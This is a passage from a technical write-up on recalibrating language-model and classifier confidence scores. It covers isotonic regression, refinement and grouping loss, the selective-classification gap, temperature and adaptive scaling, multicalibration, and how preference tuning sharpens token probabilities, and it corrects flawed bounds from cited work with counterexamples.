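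They also prove a geometric version of this result, that the ROC curve after isotonic regression is the convex hull of the original curve. Each score group contributes one segment to an ROC curve, and the segment is steeper when the group has a higher ratio of correct to incorrect answers. If accuracy falls steadily as the score falls, the segments become flatter from left to right. A group that is less accurate than the next lower-scoring group makes a dent in the curve. Isotonic regression merges the two groups, which replaces the dent with a straight line. When no dents remain, the curve is the convex hull.

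The proof starts from a different plot, which shows the number of correct answers against the total number of answers, both counted from the lowest score upwards. Isotonic regression returns the slopes of the highest convex curve that stays on or below this plot. A linear change of axes turns the plot into the ROC curve and the convex curve into the ROC curve's convex hull.

This guarantee covers only the answers used for fitting. With few labels, a dent may be due to chance, such as one correct answer scoring just below an incorrect one. The flat step that removes the dent also ties new answers whose original order was informative, which can lower their AUROC. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues found some evidence of such a loss in *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of dozens of recalibration methods with nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images. Plain isotonic regression had a worse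 Brier score than a variant that replaces the flat steps with sloping lines. However, the Brier score also reflects calibration, and the benchmark contains no language models.

### The refinement limit

If discrimination means refinement loss, no function $g$ of the score $S$ can improve it, even one more flexible than a strictly increasing map. *Rethinking Early Stopping*, by Berta and colleagues, proves that refinement loss is the lowest loss any function of the score can reach. Anything that can be computed from $g(S)$ can also be computed from $S$, so the lowest loss reachable from $g(S)$ cannot be below the lowest loss reachable from $S$.

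For the Brier score, the exact cost of a map has a simple form. Let $C = P(Y=1 \mid S)$ be the accuracy at each old score and $C' = P(Y=1 \mid g(S))$ the accuracy at each new one. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[C'(1-C')]}_{\text{refinement loss after}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]}_{\text{refinement loss before}} + \mathbb{E}\big[(C-C')^2\big]$$

The last term is positive if the map merges scores with different accuracies, and zero otherwise. For the ten answers, a constant map gives $0.24 = 0.20 + 0.04$.

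Charpentier and Fernandes Machado state that, for any proper loss, the best possible map replaces each score with $C$, and every other map adds a penalty equal to its average divergence from $C$. Recalibration can therefore remove miscalibration, but it cannot reduce grouping loss or irreducible uncertainty.

Dey and colleagues illustrate the loss that remains after recalibration with a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time. All its errors come from confusing minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 makes the score perfectly calibrated and lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. A reader could find every error by checking the units, but no function of the score can separate the wrong answers from the right ones, because they all have the same score.

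Since a recalibration map cannot lower refinement loss, any fall in a proper loss on a large enough test set must come from better calibration, and any damage to refinement raises the loss. *CalArena* (Berta et al.) therefore ranks methods by how much they reduce the Brier score. For the ten answers, the map to 0.8 and 0.4 reduces it by 0.143. A constant score of 0.6 also has an ECE of 0 but reduces the Brier score by only 0.103.

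However, a low refinement loss does not guarantee that anyone can use the information in a score. Suppose every question in a finite collection has a unique score. The score then identifies the question, so some function of it could in principle give the true chance of a correct answer for each question. Dey and colleagues note that such a function may be very hard to learn. So if a predictor that reads the question does better than a fitted recalibration map, this alone doesn't prove that the score lacks the information.

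### When accuracy does not rise with the score

A map that reorders answers can raise AUROC without adding information, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores and refinement loss does not. The simplest example is the decreasing map $g(s) = 1 - s$, which turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. It is useful when wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones, as in some measured cases with token probabilities.

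Inversions can also affect only part of the range. In the following example, six answers have three possible scores, and the middle score is the most accurate:

| Old score | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | After isotonic regression | After mapping to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 0.0 | 2 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two maps have different effects:

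| | Old score | Isotonic regression | Mapping to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Brier score | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Refinement loss | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.083 |

Isotonic regression raises AUROC because it merges the top two groups, which were in the wrong order. It also raises refinement loss, because answers from the fully accurate group now have the same score as answers from the less accurate group. The unrestricted map keeps the groups apart and puts them in the right order.

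Dey and colleagues call the difference in refinement loss, $0.125 - 0.083 = 1/24$, the *pooling gap*. They prove that the best non-decreasing map is perfectly calibrated but still has this gap wherever accuracy falls as the score rises. A reliability diagram of the recalibrated scores would therefore not reveal it. Their example has the same three scores but grades answers 0, 1 or ½ instead of marking them right or wrong. In that version, the score would predict the grade perfectly if the map did not have to preserve the order.

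Mapping each score to its accuracy gives the highest AUROC that any function of the score can reach. In the notation used for mergers, swapping two neighbouring groups when the lower-ranked one is more accurate changes AUROC by $(P_2N_1 - P_1N_2)/(PN)$. This change is positive and twice the gain from merging the two groups. Such swaps can continue until the groups are in order of accuracy, and each one raises AUROC. In the six-answer example, one swap raises AUROC by 2/9, from 0.72 to 0.94. The same order is best for withholding answers, since at any coverage the most accurate selection takes the most accurate groups first.

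If accuracy already rises with the score, no function of the score, monotone or not, can raise AUROC, because the existing order is already the best one. Accuracy does rise with the score for the ten answers, so 0.71 is the highest AUROC obtainable from their two confidence values.

If the score orders answers by their true chance of being correct, given everything known about them, only its scale can be wrong. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) shows that isotonic regression applied to the best possible ranking recovers the true probabilities.

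The accuracy at each score has to be estimated, so a map that can reorder answers may do so because of chance rather than a real inversion. Berta and colleagues compared isotonic regression with unrestricted binning on a standard tabular dataset. Unrestricted binning overfitted as the number of bins grew, while isotonic regression stopped adding bins near the number that gave the lowest test loss. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues improved a recalibration map made of decision trees by forcing it to preserve the order of the scores. A monotone map is therefore a sensible default, and reversing part of the order requires enough labelled answers to show that the inversion is real.

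### The selective-classification gap

For someone who withholds doubtful answers, the practical question is how far the accuracy-coverage curve lies below the best possible one. Rabanser and Papernot call this distance the *selective-classification gap*. For a model with overall accuracy $a$, at coverage $c$, it is

$$\Delta(c) = \overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c) - \mathrm{acc}_c$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_c$ is the accuracy on the answers kept, and $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}$ is the oracle curve, the best possible curve from the previous section. The oracle curve equals 1 up to coverage $a$ and $a/c$ beyond it. In the ten-answer example at 50% coverage, the oracle's accuracy is 1.0 and the score's is 0.8, so the gap is 0.2. Mapping 0.99 and 0.90 to 0.8 and 0.4 doesn't change this gap. Averaged over all coverage levels, the gap is 0.17 both before and after the mapping.

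Rabanser and Papernot try to divide the gap into causes. Their theorem covers questions with two possible answers, say yes and no. Let $\eta$ be the chance that "yes" is right, given the question, and let $m = \max(\eta, 1-\eta)$ be the chance that the better of the two answers is right. As before, $Q$ is the chance that the model's own answer is right. $A_c$ is the set of questions the score keeps, and $A_c^*$ is the equally large set with the highest values of $Q$. The bound adds up four terms:

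- Bayes noise, $\mathbb{E}[1 - m \mid A_c]$, is the error rate that would remain if every kept question had the better answer.
- Approximation error, $\mathbb{E}\big[|Q - \eta| \,\big|\, A_c\big]$, is meant to capture how much worse the model's answers are than the best ones.
- Ranking error, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[Q \mid A_c^*] - \mathbb{E}[Q \mid A_c]$, is the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong questions.
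- Statistical error, $K\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ for some constant $K$, allows for measuring the gap on only $n$ test answers. With it, the bound is supposed to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The theorem's claim that the true gap is at most the sum of the first three terms is false as stated. Suppose "yes" is right 10% of the time, nothing in the questions indicates when, and the model always answers "yes". Its accuracy is 0.1 at every coverage. At 10% coverage the oracle curve is at 1, so the gap is 0.9. The Bayes noise is 0.1. The approximation error is zero because $Q$ equals $\eta$ whenever the model answers "yes", however bad that answer is. The ranking error is also zero because all the questions are equally uncertain. The three terms therefore sum to 0.1, which is less than the gap.

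The proof wrongly replaces the distance between the oracle curve and $\mathbb{E}[Q \mid A_c^*]$ with the average of $Q$ minus actual correctness over the kept answers. That average is always zero, because $Q$ is defined as the expected correctness. The proof also assumes that the share of answers certain to be right is at least $a$, but it is at most $a$, and in the counterexample it is zero.

A correct version starts from an identity:

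$$\Delta(c) = \Big(\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(a,c) - \mathbb{E}[Q \mid A_c^*]\Big) + \varepsilon_{\mathrm{rank}}(c)$$

The bracket is the part of the gap that would remain even if the score ranked questions perfectly by $Q$. Since the oracle curve never exceeds 1, the bracket is at most

$$\mathbb{E}[1 - m \mid A_c^*] + \mathbb{E}[m - Q \mid A_c^*]$$

The two terms are again a noise term and an approximation term, but both are now averages over the ideal set, and the approximation term compares the model's answer with the better one. In the counterexample, the noise term is 0.1 and the approximation term is 0.8, which add up to the full gap of 0.9.

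The statistical term also needs a correction. At coverage $c$, only about $cn$ test answers remain, so the sampling error grows as coverage shrinks. With 1,000 test answers and 1% coverage, the measured accuracy depends on ten answers. No single constant works for every coverage level, but replacing $n$ with $cn$ gives the right order of magnitude.

These corrections do not weaken the conclusion about recalibration. A strictly increasing map changes neither the answers nor the sets that a cut-off can keep, so every term stays the same, including the approximation error, which Rabanser and Papernot say monotone recalibration reduces. Isotonic regression can change the kept sets by creating ties, and histogram binning, which replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, can even reverse the order when a higher bin is less accurate than a lower one, although Rabanser and Papernot count both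 among the maps that leave the kept sets intact. Rabanser's thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which contains an earlier version of the work, says that monotone recalibration cannot reduce the gap, and this is right for strictly increasing maps of the score.

As with grouping loss, the scores alone do not determine how much of a gap is ranking error. If each of the ten answers had a chance of being right equal to its group's accuracy, the ranking error is zero and no other confidence signal could close the gap of 0.2. If $Q$ is always 0 or 1, the whole gap is ranking error, which a better signal could remove. One test is to train a second model to predict the first model's errors from the questions and answers. If it ranks new answers better than the best function of the score does, a better signal can remove some of the gap. If it does not, the result is less informative, because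 a stronger predictor might still succeed.

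## Recalibration methods that can reorder answers

The invariance proof covers maps that compute the new score from the old score alone. It does not apply when the new score also depends on other information, such as the logits of the unchosen options, the subject of the question or the network's internal activations. Two answers with the same old score can then get different new ones, so both the ranking and the refinement loss can improve or worsen.

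### One temperature for all logits

As Rabanser and Papernot point out, temperature scaling is monotone for the logits but not necessarily for the softmax probabilities. Take two questions with three options each:

| Logits | Top probability at $T=1$ | Top probability at $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −2, −20 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| 0, −3, −3 | 0.909 | 0.691 |

At temperature 1 the second answer ranks higher, and at temperature 2 the first does. If $d_j$ is the distance of option $j$ below the top logit, the confidence score is

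$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the options the model did not choose. A higher temperature increases every term in the sum. The first question has only one serious rival to the chosen option, while the second has two, so its sum grows faster. The two scores are equal at $T = 1/\ln 2$, or about 1.44, where both are 0.80.

With only two options, the sum has one term, and the score is $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$. At any temperature, the answer with the larger $d$ gets the higher score, so changing the temperature cannot reorder the answers.

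With three options, the old score alone does not determine the new one. Logits of 0, −2.693 and −2.693 also give a top probability of 0.881 at temperature 1, but at temperature 2 it is 0.658 instead of 0.731. A map applied only to the top probability would give these two answers the same score, but temperature scaling can separate them because it uses all the logits. At very low temperatures, the ranking depends on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, and at very high temperatures, on the gap between the top logit and the average logit.

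Two answers swap order whenever their score curves cross somewhere between temperature 1 and the fitted temperature. If the first question's logits are 0, $-d$ and −20, and the second's stay the same, moving from temperature 1 to 2 reverses the order for every $d$ between 1.61 and 2.31. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps affect only a "vanishingly small" subset of inputs because two curves cross only at isolated temperatures, but the fitted temperature doesn't have to be at a crossing for a swap to occur. Experiments are needed to determine how often real answers swap and whether the swaps matter.

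Temperature scaling can reorder free-text answers even if only two tokens are plausible at each position, because each answer's score combines several token probabilities. Suppose one answer has token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, and another has 0.80 and 0.80. Their geometric means are 0.77 and 0.80. At temperature 2, the token probabilities become 0.91 and 0.55 for the first answer and 0.67 and 0.67 for the second. The means are then 0.71 and 0.67, so the first answer now ranks higher. Raising the original geometric means to a positive power would keep the order, because that function is strictly increasing.

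### Why studies of calibration and abstention disagree

Rabanser and Papernot cite two conflicting findings on how calibration affects a model's ability to withhold answers that are wrong. Zhu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that calibration can make a model worse at this. Galil and colleagues (2023) compared 523 image classifiers and found that temperature scaling can make models better at it.

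Both can be right, because changing the temperature can improve or worsen the order of the answers. In the table above, if the first answer is correct and the second is wrong, a temperature of 2 puts them in the right order. If the second is the correct one, the same temperature reverses an order that was already right. Engineers choose $T$ to make the probabilities fit the labels, which doesn't ensure that the swaps improve the order. The result can therefore depend on the model and the data.

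Calibration methods also differ greatly in how they affect the ranking. A strictly increasing map of the score leaves the ranking unchanged. Histogram binning creates ties. *Vector scaling* gives each class its own multiplier and offset, so it can even change which answer the model chooses. Rabanser's thesis recommended both vector scaling and a form of binning to improve the ranking, but the later paper with Papernot advises against them, citing Le-Coz and colleagues (2024), who found that histogram binning and vector scaling consistently lowered AUROC. Some other methods act during training and also change the model's accuracy. A claim that calibration helps or harms abstention is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the method.

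One result on question answering suggests that a single temperature can reduce calibration error while leaving right and wrong answers poorly separated. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) tested a system that answered 32.9% of the questions correctly on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Temperature scaling reduced the system's ECE from 27.1 to 4.0 percentage points, but its MacroCE only from 43.6 to 42.5. MacroCE averages the distance between confidence and correctness separately for right and wrong answers, then takes the mean of the two.

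MacroCE has a simple relation to average confidence. If $m_1$ is the mean confidence on correct answers and $m_0$ the mean on wrong ones, then

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - (m_1 - m_0)\big)$$

The mean confidence of correct answers was therefore only 12.8 points higher than that of wrong answers before temperature scaling, and still only 15.0 points higher afterwards. Unlike AUROC, this difference depends on the scale of the scores, so it doesn't show how many answers changed rank.

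### A temperature for each token

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) replace the single temperature with one for each token. They argue that a single temperature fits badly because preference tuning distorts confidence more on some inputs than on others, and because the tokens that carry the answer make up only a small part of a text.

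This method adds a small network, the calibration head, to a frozen language model. At each position, the head takes the model's last hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its logits, and outputs one number $\tau$. The method then multiplies all the logits at that position by $e^{\tau}$, which is the same as using a temperature of $e^{-\tau}$. Because the multiplier is always positive, the candidate tokens at that position keep their order.

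The order *across* questions can change even with two options. Suppose the top option leads by 3 logits on one question and by 2 on another, which gives probabilities of 0.953 and 0.881. If the head assigns temperatures of 3 and 1, the probabilities become 0.731 and 0.881, which reverses the order. A suitable temperature can give a two-option answer any score between 0.5 and 1, so the head could produce any ranking. Its usefulness therefore depends on what it can learn from the hidden states.

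Xie and colleagues trained the head on a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. Let $y$ be the next token in the reference answer, $\hat{p}_i$ the adjusted probability of token $i$, and $V$ the vocabulary. The loss is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\log \hat{p}_y & \text{if } y \text{ is the model's most probable token} \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{i \in V}\log \hat{p}_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

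When the model's first choice matches the reference, the loss favors a sharper distribution. When it doesn't match, the loss favors a flat one.

Minimizing the usual cross-entropy loss can make the model more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the top token has a logit of 0, the reference token has −0.1 and thirty others have −3. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the cross-entropy by raising the reference token's probability from 0.27 to 0.43, but it also raises the wrong top token's probability from 0.29 to 0.53. On MMLU, the new loss gave an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.149 for the better of ordinary cross-entropy and label smoothing.

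The weight $\alpha$ controls the level of confidence. Let $q$ be the chance that the model's first choice matches the reference. If the head could set the top probability freely and spread the rest evenly over a large vocabulary, the loss would be lowest at

$$\hat{p}_{\text{top}} = \frac{(1-\alpha)q}{(1-\alpha)q + \alpha(1-q)}$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, the value used for the main results, this equals $q$. At $\alpha = 0.6$ and $q = 0.8$, it is only 0.73. Xie and colleagues found that 0.6 worked slightly better on MMLU but worse on TriviaQA, and did not try higher values because the model was becoming underconfident. In this idealized case the top probability also rises with $q$, so the loss rewards a useful ranking of tokens. However, $q$ measures agreement with a reference text, so a correct answer in different words counts as a mismatch.

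Xie and colleagues report improvements of 10–50% in calibration over the next best method. They measured accuracy, ECE and the Brier score, but neither AUROC nor an accuracy-coverage curve. Some information about discrimination is still recoverable from these numbers. The calibration term of the Brier score is the average squared gap, which cannot be less than the square of the average gap. Refinement loss is therefore at most the Brier score minus ECE squared. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a preference-tuned model, this gives:

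| Benchmark and method | ECE | Brier score | Upper limit on refinement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, uncorrected | 0.298 | 0.313 | 0.224 |
| MMLU, one temperature | 0.270 | 0.295 | 0.222 |
| MMLU, adaptive | 0.125 | 0.227 | 0.211 |
| TriviaQA, uncorrected | 0.221 | 0.239 | 0.190 |
| TriviaQA, one temperature | 0.187 | 0.224 | 0.189 |
| TriviaQA, adaptive | 0.069 | 0.217 | 0.212 |

The MMLU results are consistent with better discrimination but don't prove it, because the uncorrected score's refinement loss may be well below its upper limit.

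On TriviaQA, the adaptive method's reordering probably made discrimination worse. The uncorrected score has a refinement loss of at most 0.190. To match that, the adaptive score would need a calibration term of at least 0.027, although its average gap between confidence and accuracy is only 0.069. This would require very large errors on a small share of the answers, such as a gap of 0.39 on 18% of them and none on the rest. The bins could also hide some calibration error. The larger Llama-2-13b-Chat shows a similar pattern on TriviaQA, where the adaptive method's Brier score was 0.200, compared with 0.185 for a single temperature, at almost the same ECE.

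### Separate maps for separate subjects

A simpler way to use extra information is to fit one recalibration map per subject. Suppose a model answers twenty geography questions and twenty chess questions, and its confidence is always 0.95 or 0.80:

| Subject | Confidence | Answers | Correct | After one shared map | After one map per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.95 | 10 | 9 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
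| Geography | 0.80 | 10 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Chess | 0.95 | 10 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Chess | 0.80 | 10 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The shared map replaces each score with the accuracy of all answers that received that score, across both subjects. The new scores are perfectly calibrated on the forty answers, and AUROC stays at 0.63. No other function of the score could raise AUROC, because accuracy already rises with the score.

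Each of the two subject maps is strictly increasing, but together they raise the pooled AUROC to 0.84. They also reduce refinement loss from 0.234 to 0.158, and the difference of 0.076 is grouping loss.

AUROC within each subject stays the same, at 0.66 for geography and 0.70 for chess. The whole gain comes from the 260 pairs with a correct answer from one subject and an incorrect answer from the other, where AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.92. This helps a service that handles both subjects and must decide which answers to withhold, but not a program that only answers chess questions.

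*Multicalibration* extends this idea to many groups, which may overlap. A score is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within every group in some chosen collection. With $S$ for the confidence score and $Y$ for correctness, as before, one way to measure violations is

$$\max_{c}\;\big|\,\mathbb{E}[(Y - S)\,c(X)]\,\big|$$

where each function $c$ picks out or weights part of the data, using any available information $X$ about the question, the answer and the model's internal state. In the example, the shared map has an average confidence of 0.525 on both subjects, but accuracy is 0.80 in geography and 0.25 in chess. The function that equals 1 on chess and 0 on geography therefore reveals a violation of 0.14, although the score is calibrated overall.

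One can train a calibrator that takes the model's features as input instead of listing the groups in advance. Rabanser and Papernot relate the two approaches using a theorem of Gollakota and colleagues (2025). If a second predictor also estimates whether each answer is right, its *advantage* is the Brier score of the original confidence minus its own. In the example, the subject maps have an advantage of $0.234 - 0.158 = 0.076$ over the shared map. The theorem shows that such an advantage is possible if and only if the original score violates multicalibration for a related collection of groups.

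Rabanser and Papernot conclude that the ranking error at any coverage is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Adv}}$, where $\mathrm{Adv}$ is the largest advantage any predictor can reach. This is false at low coverage. Suppose 1% of answers are certain to be right, the rest are certain to be wrong, and every answer has a confidence of 0.01. A perfect predictor has an advantage of 0.0099, so the bound is 0.14. Yet at 1% coverage, the ideal selection is 100% accurate and a random one 1% accurate, a ranking error of 0.99. The proof drops a factor of $1/c$, where $c$ is the coverage. A correct bound is

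$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{rank}}(c) \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{Adv}}{c}}$$

To derive the bound, we start with the best predictor, which outputs $Q$, the true chance that an answer is right. Its advantage is therefore $\mathbb{E}[(Q-S)^2]$. Replacing $Q$ with $Q - S$ in the definition of the ranking error cannot reduce the error, because the actual selection has the highest scores $S$. The two selections differ on at most a fraction $2c$ of all answers, so the bound follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

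A predictor's large advantage over a confidence score also does not necessarily mean that the score ranks answers poorly. If the score is overconfident, the predictor can beat it just by correcting its scale. Comparing the predictor with a recalibrated version of the score avoids this problem.

### What Rabanser and Papernot measured

Their main experiment on recalibration used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and three networks of increasing size. They compared four confidence scores:

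- the MSP;
- the MSP after temperature scaling;
- the score from self-adaptive training, which adds an "abstain" class and relabels doubtful examples during training;
- the score from a deep ensemble, which averages five networks trained from different starting points.

The outcome was the selective-classification gap averaged over all coverage levels. The values below are averages over five runs, as given in Rabanser's thesis:

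| Network | Measure | MSP | Temperature | Self-adaptive | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling changed the gap by at most 0.001, even where it almost eliminated ECE. With 100 classes, many swaps were possible, so either few occurred or their effects mostly cancelled out. Self-adaptive training reduced the gap by 6–15%, and the ensemble reduced it by 16–24%.

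These reductions do not directly measure better ranking, because both methods train new networks, which can give different answers and have different accuracy, and accuracy affects the gap. With a constant score, a model of accuracy $a$ has an average gap of $-a\ln a$, which is 0.31 at 60% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%, so part of the ensemble's gain may come from better answers. The table also does not support the paper's claim that feature-aware calibrators improve the ranking, because neither method is a calibrator fitted afterwards to a frozen model.

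The closest test of that claim is a separate experiment in which Rabanser and Papernot trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the other 20% to fit a small network that predicted errors from the ResNet's 512 internal features. On CIFAR-100, this predictor's advantage over both MSP and the temperature-scaled score grew considerably as the ResNet's training went on. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, the advantage stayed near zero. On Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs in 196 classes, the predictor added little only for the ensemble. This suggests that the features of some models contain information about errors that the confidence score lacks. But Rabanser and Papernot report only the change in advantage since the first epoch and don't use the predictor to rank answers, so how much it could reduce the gap is unknown.

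On language data, they tested the instruction-tuned, 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on MMLU and the science questions of ARC-Challenge, using the MSP of the first answer token as the score. They report that temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the gap unchanged, even though a single temperature can reorder answers when questions have more than two options. An ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both.

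They also found that going from 4 to 12 billion parameters reduced the gap from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU and from 0.114 to 0.091 on ARC-Challenge. But MMLU accuracy rose from 59.6% to 74.5%, so this improvement too may have little to do with ranking. Differences in accuracy may similarly explain why the 4-billion-parameter model had a gap of 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, since a model that is right 98% of the time has a gap of only 0.02 even if it gives every answer the same confidence.

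### Labels, overfitting and distribution shift

Calibrators that use more information have more parameters to fit. With 1,000 labelled answers spread evenly over the 57 subjects of MMLU, each subject has about 18. If the true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 18 answers has a standard error of about 0.11. Two equally difficult subjects would typically appear to differ in accuracy by about 0.15, and maps fitted separately to each subject would rank one subject's answers above the other's because of sampling error. One remedy is to fit a shared map and penalize each subject's deviation from it.

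In the *CalArena* benchmark, Berta and colleagues found that general-purpose learning methods were not competitive as calibrators unless adapted to the task. They note that calibration sets are usually small, so the standard methods restrict the shape of the map. With many classes, however, methods designed to use the whole set of class probabilities were essential. The right balance between restriction and flexibility may differ for language models, which the benchmark does not include.

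The problem is worse for language models because their vocabularies are large. *Matrix scaling*, which lets every logit influence every other, has as many parameters as the square of the vocabulary size, so Xie and colleagues left it out as infeasible. They did test vector scaling, which needs only a multiplier and an offset per token, but on MMLU it increased the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.298 to 0.324. Their adaptive method improved calibration on MMLU without any labelled MMLU answers, so a flexible calibrator can transfer to new questions. However, the TriviaQA results suggest that good calibration after such a transfer does not guarantee a good ranking.

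Changes in the data can also make reordering harmful. Suppose that the two subjects in the example above swap accuracies on new questions. The per-subject maps still place every geography answer above every chess answer, so AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.29. The original score and the shared map would both still have an AUROC of 0.63. A strictly increasing map of the score can become badly calibrated when the data change, but it can never rank answers worse than the original score does. Calibrators that use more than the score lack this guarantee, so their ranking needs to be tested on data that resemble the questions they will be used on.

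## Which damage preference tuning does to token probabilities

Preference tuning can make a model overconfident through a change that a simple map can undo or through one that no map can undo. The reliability diagrams may look much the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires comparing the model's scores before and after tuning.

### Five kinds of damage

Suppose a base model gives twenty answers a token probability of 0.90, and 18 of them are right. It gives twenty other answers 0.60, and 12 of those are right. These scores are calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.70. The table shows what tuning might do to the scores of the same forty answers:

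| Damage | First twenty (18 right) | Other twenty (12 right) | AUROC | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | None needed |
| Rescaling | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.70 | Strictly increasing map |
| Saturation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 if rounded | Map fitted on the logits |
| Inversion | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.30 | Decreasing map |
| Reordering | Ten at 0.99 (9 right), ten at 0.95 (9 right) | Ten at 0.99 (6 right), ten at 0.95 (6 right) | 0.50 | Another signal or further training |

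*Rescaling* changes the numbers but keeps the order. Mapping 0.99 back to 0.90 and 0.95 back to 0.60 repairs it completely.

*Saturation* is extreme rescaling that pushes almost every score close to 1. It preserves the ranking as long as the computer stores the tiny differences between scores. With two options, a lead of 20 logits gives a probability of 0.999999998. The common 32-bit number format rounds the probability to exactly 1 once the lead exceeds about 17, and bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many language models use, does so from about 6. The leads still differ after this rounding, so a map fitted on them can recover the order. If only the rounded probabilities remain, the answers tie and no map can separate them.

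In an *inversion*, the less accurate group of answers gets the higher confidence. A decreasing map repairs this, but only labelled answers can show that the map should decrease. Isotonic regression cannot fit a decreasing map, so it would give all forty answers a confidence of 0.75.

*Reordering* mixes answers that the base model's scores separated. In the table, 15 of the 20 answers at each score are right, so no function of the score can separate better answers from worse ones. The model's internal activations may still separate them.

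*Information loss* can produce the same scores as reordering, but nothing else in the model separates correct answers from incorrect ones either. In that case, only further training or an outside source, such as a search engine, can help.

### How maximizing reward sharpens probabilities

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) attribute the overconfidence of tuned models to *preference collapse*. If 60% of judges prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, a tuned model typically gives $a$ more than 60% of the two answers' combined probability. They argue that the same effect occurs in multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

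Collapse follows from the RLHF objective itself. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the objective's exact solution, in which the tuned model is the reference model reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

For two answers to the same question, this gives

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}$$

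Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that judges prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,a)-r(x,b))$. A 60% preference then means a reward difference of $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Tuning adds this difference, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds between the two answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, a typical value, it adds 4.05, so a reference model split evenly between the answers ends up at 98% to 2%. This happens even with a perfect reward model and unlimited data.

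Whether sharpening also changes the ranking of answers depends on how the reward relates to the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reward is $k \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for some positive $k$, so that judges prefer answers with higher probability under the reference model. The solution is then $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ raised to the power $1 + k/\beta$ and renormalized, which is the reference model at a lower temperature. If $k/\beta$ is 1.5, dividing the tuned logits by 2.5 restores the old probabilities exactly.

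Rewards that depend on anything else can change the order across questions. Suppose there are two questions with two options each, again at $\beta = 0.1$. The reference model gives its answer to the first question a probability of 0.80, and judges prefer that answer 60% of the time. It gives its answer to the second a probability of 0.70, and judges prefer that answer 75% of the time. Tuning raises these probabilities to 0.996 and 0.99999, so the second answer now ranks higher. This improves the ranking if the judges saw that the second answer was more likely to be true, and harms it if they just liked the wording.

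The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the reward difference dominates the sum. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the tuned model ranks answers by their reward margin alone, regardless of the reference model's uncertainty. Real training stops before it reaches the exact solution, and people later ask questions that are not in the training data, so the formula shows the direction of the effect but doesn't predict how any particular model will behave. It still gives a reason to expect that light training will mostly rescale confidence and that heavy training will change the ranking more.

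### Evidence for rescaling and saturation

The oldest evidence concerns light training. As described earlier, Kadavath and colleagues corrected their RLHF model with the same temperature of 2.5 on all three evaluations, which is stronger evidence for a common change of scale than three separately fitted temperatures would be. The result also matched earlier gender-bias tests, in which RLHF models behaved much like a base model run at a lower temperature. But they showed only calibration curves for this model, so the result doesn't establish that its confidence ranking was intact. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature scaling can't fix.

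Later models left more error behind. Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature for each of four models tuned with RLHF or DPO, and measured ECE on the chosen answers:

| Model | Tuned | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
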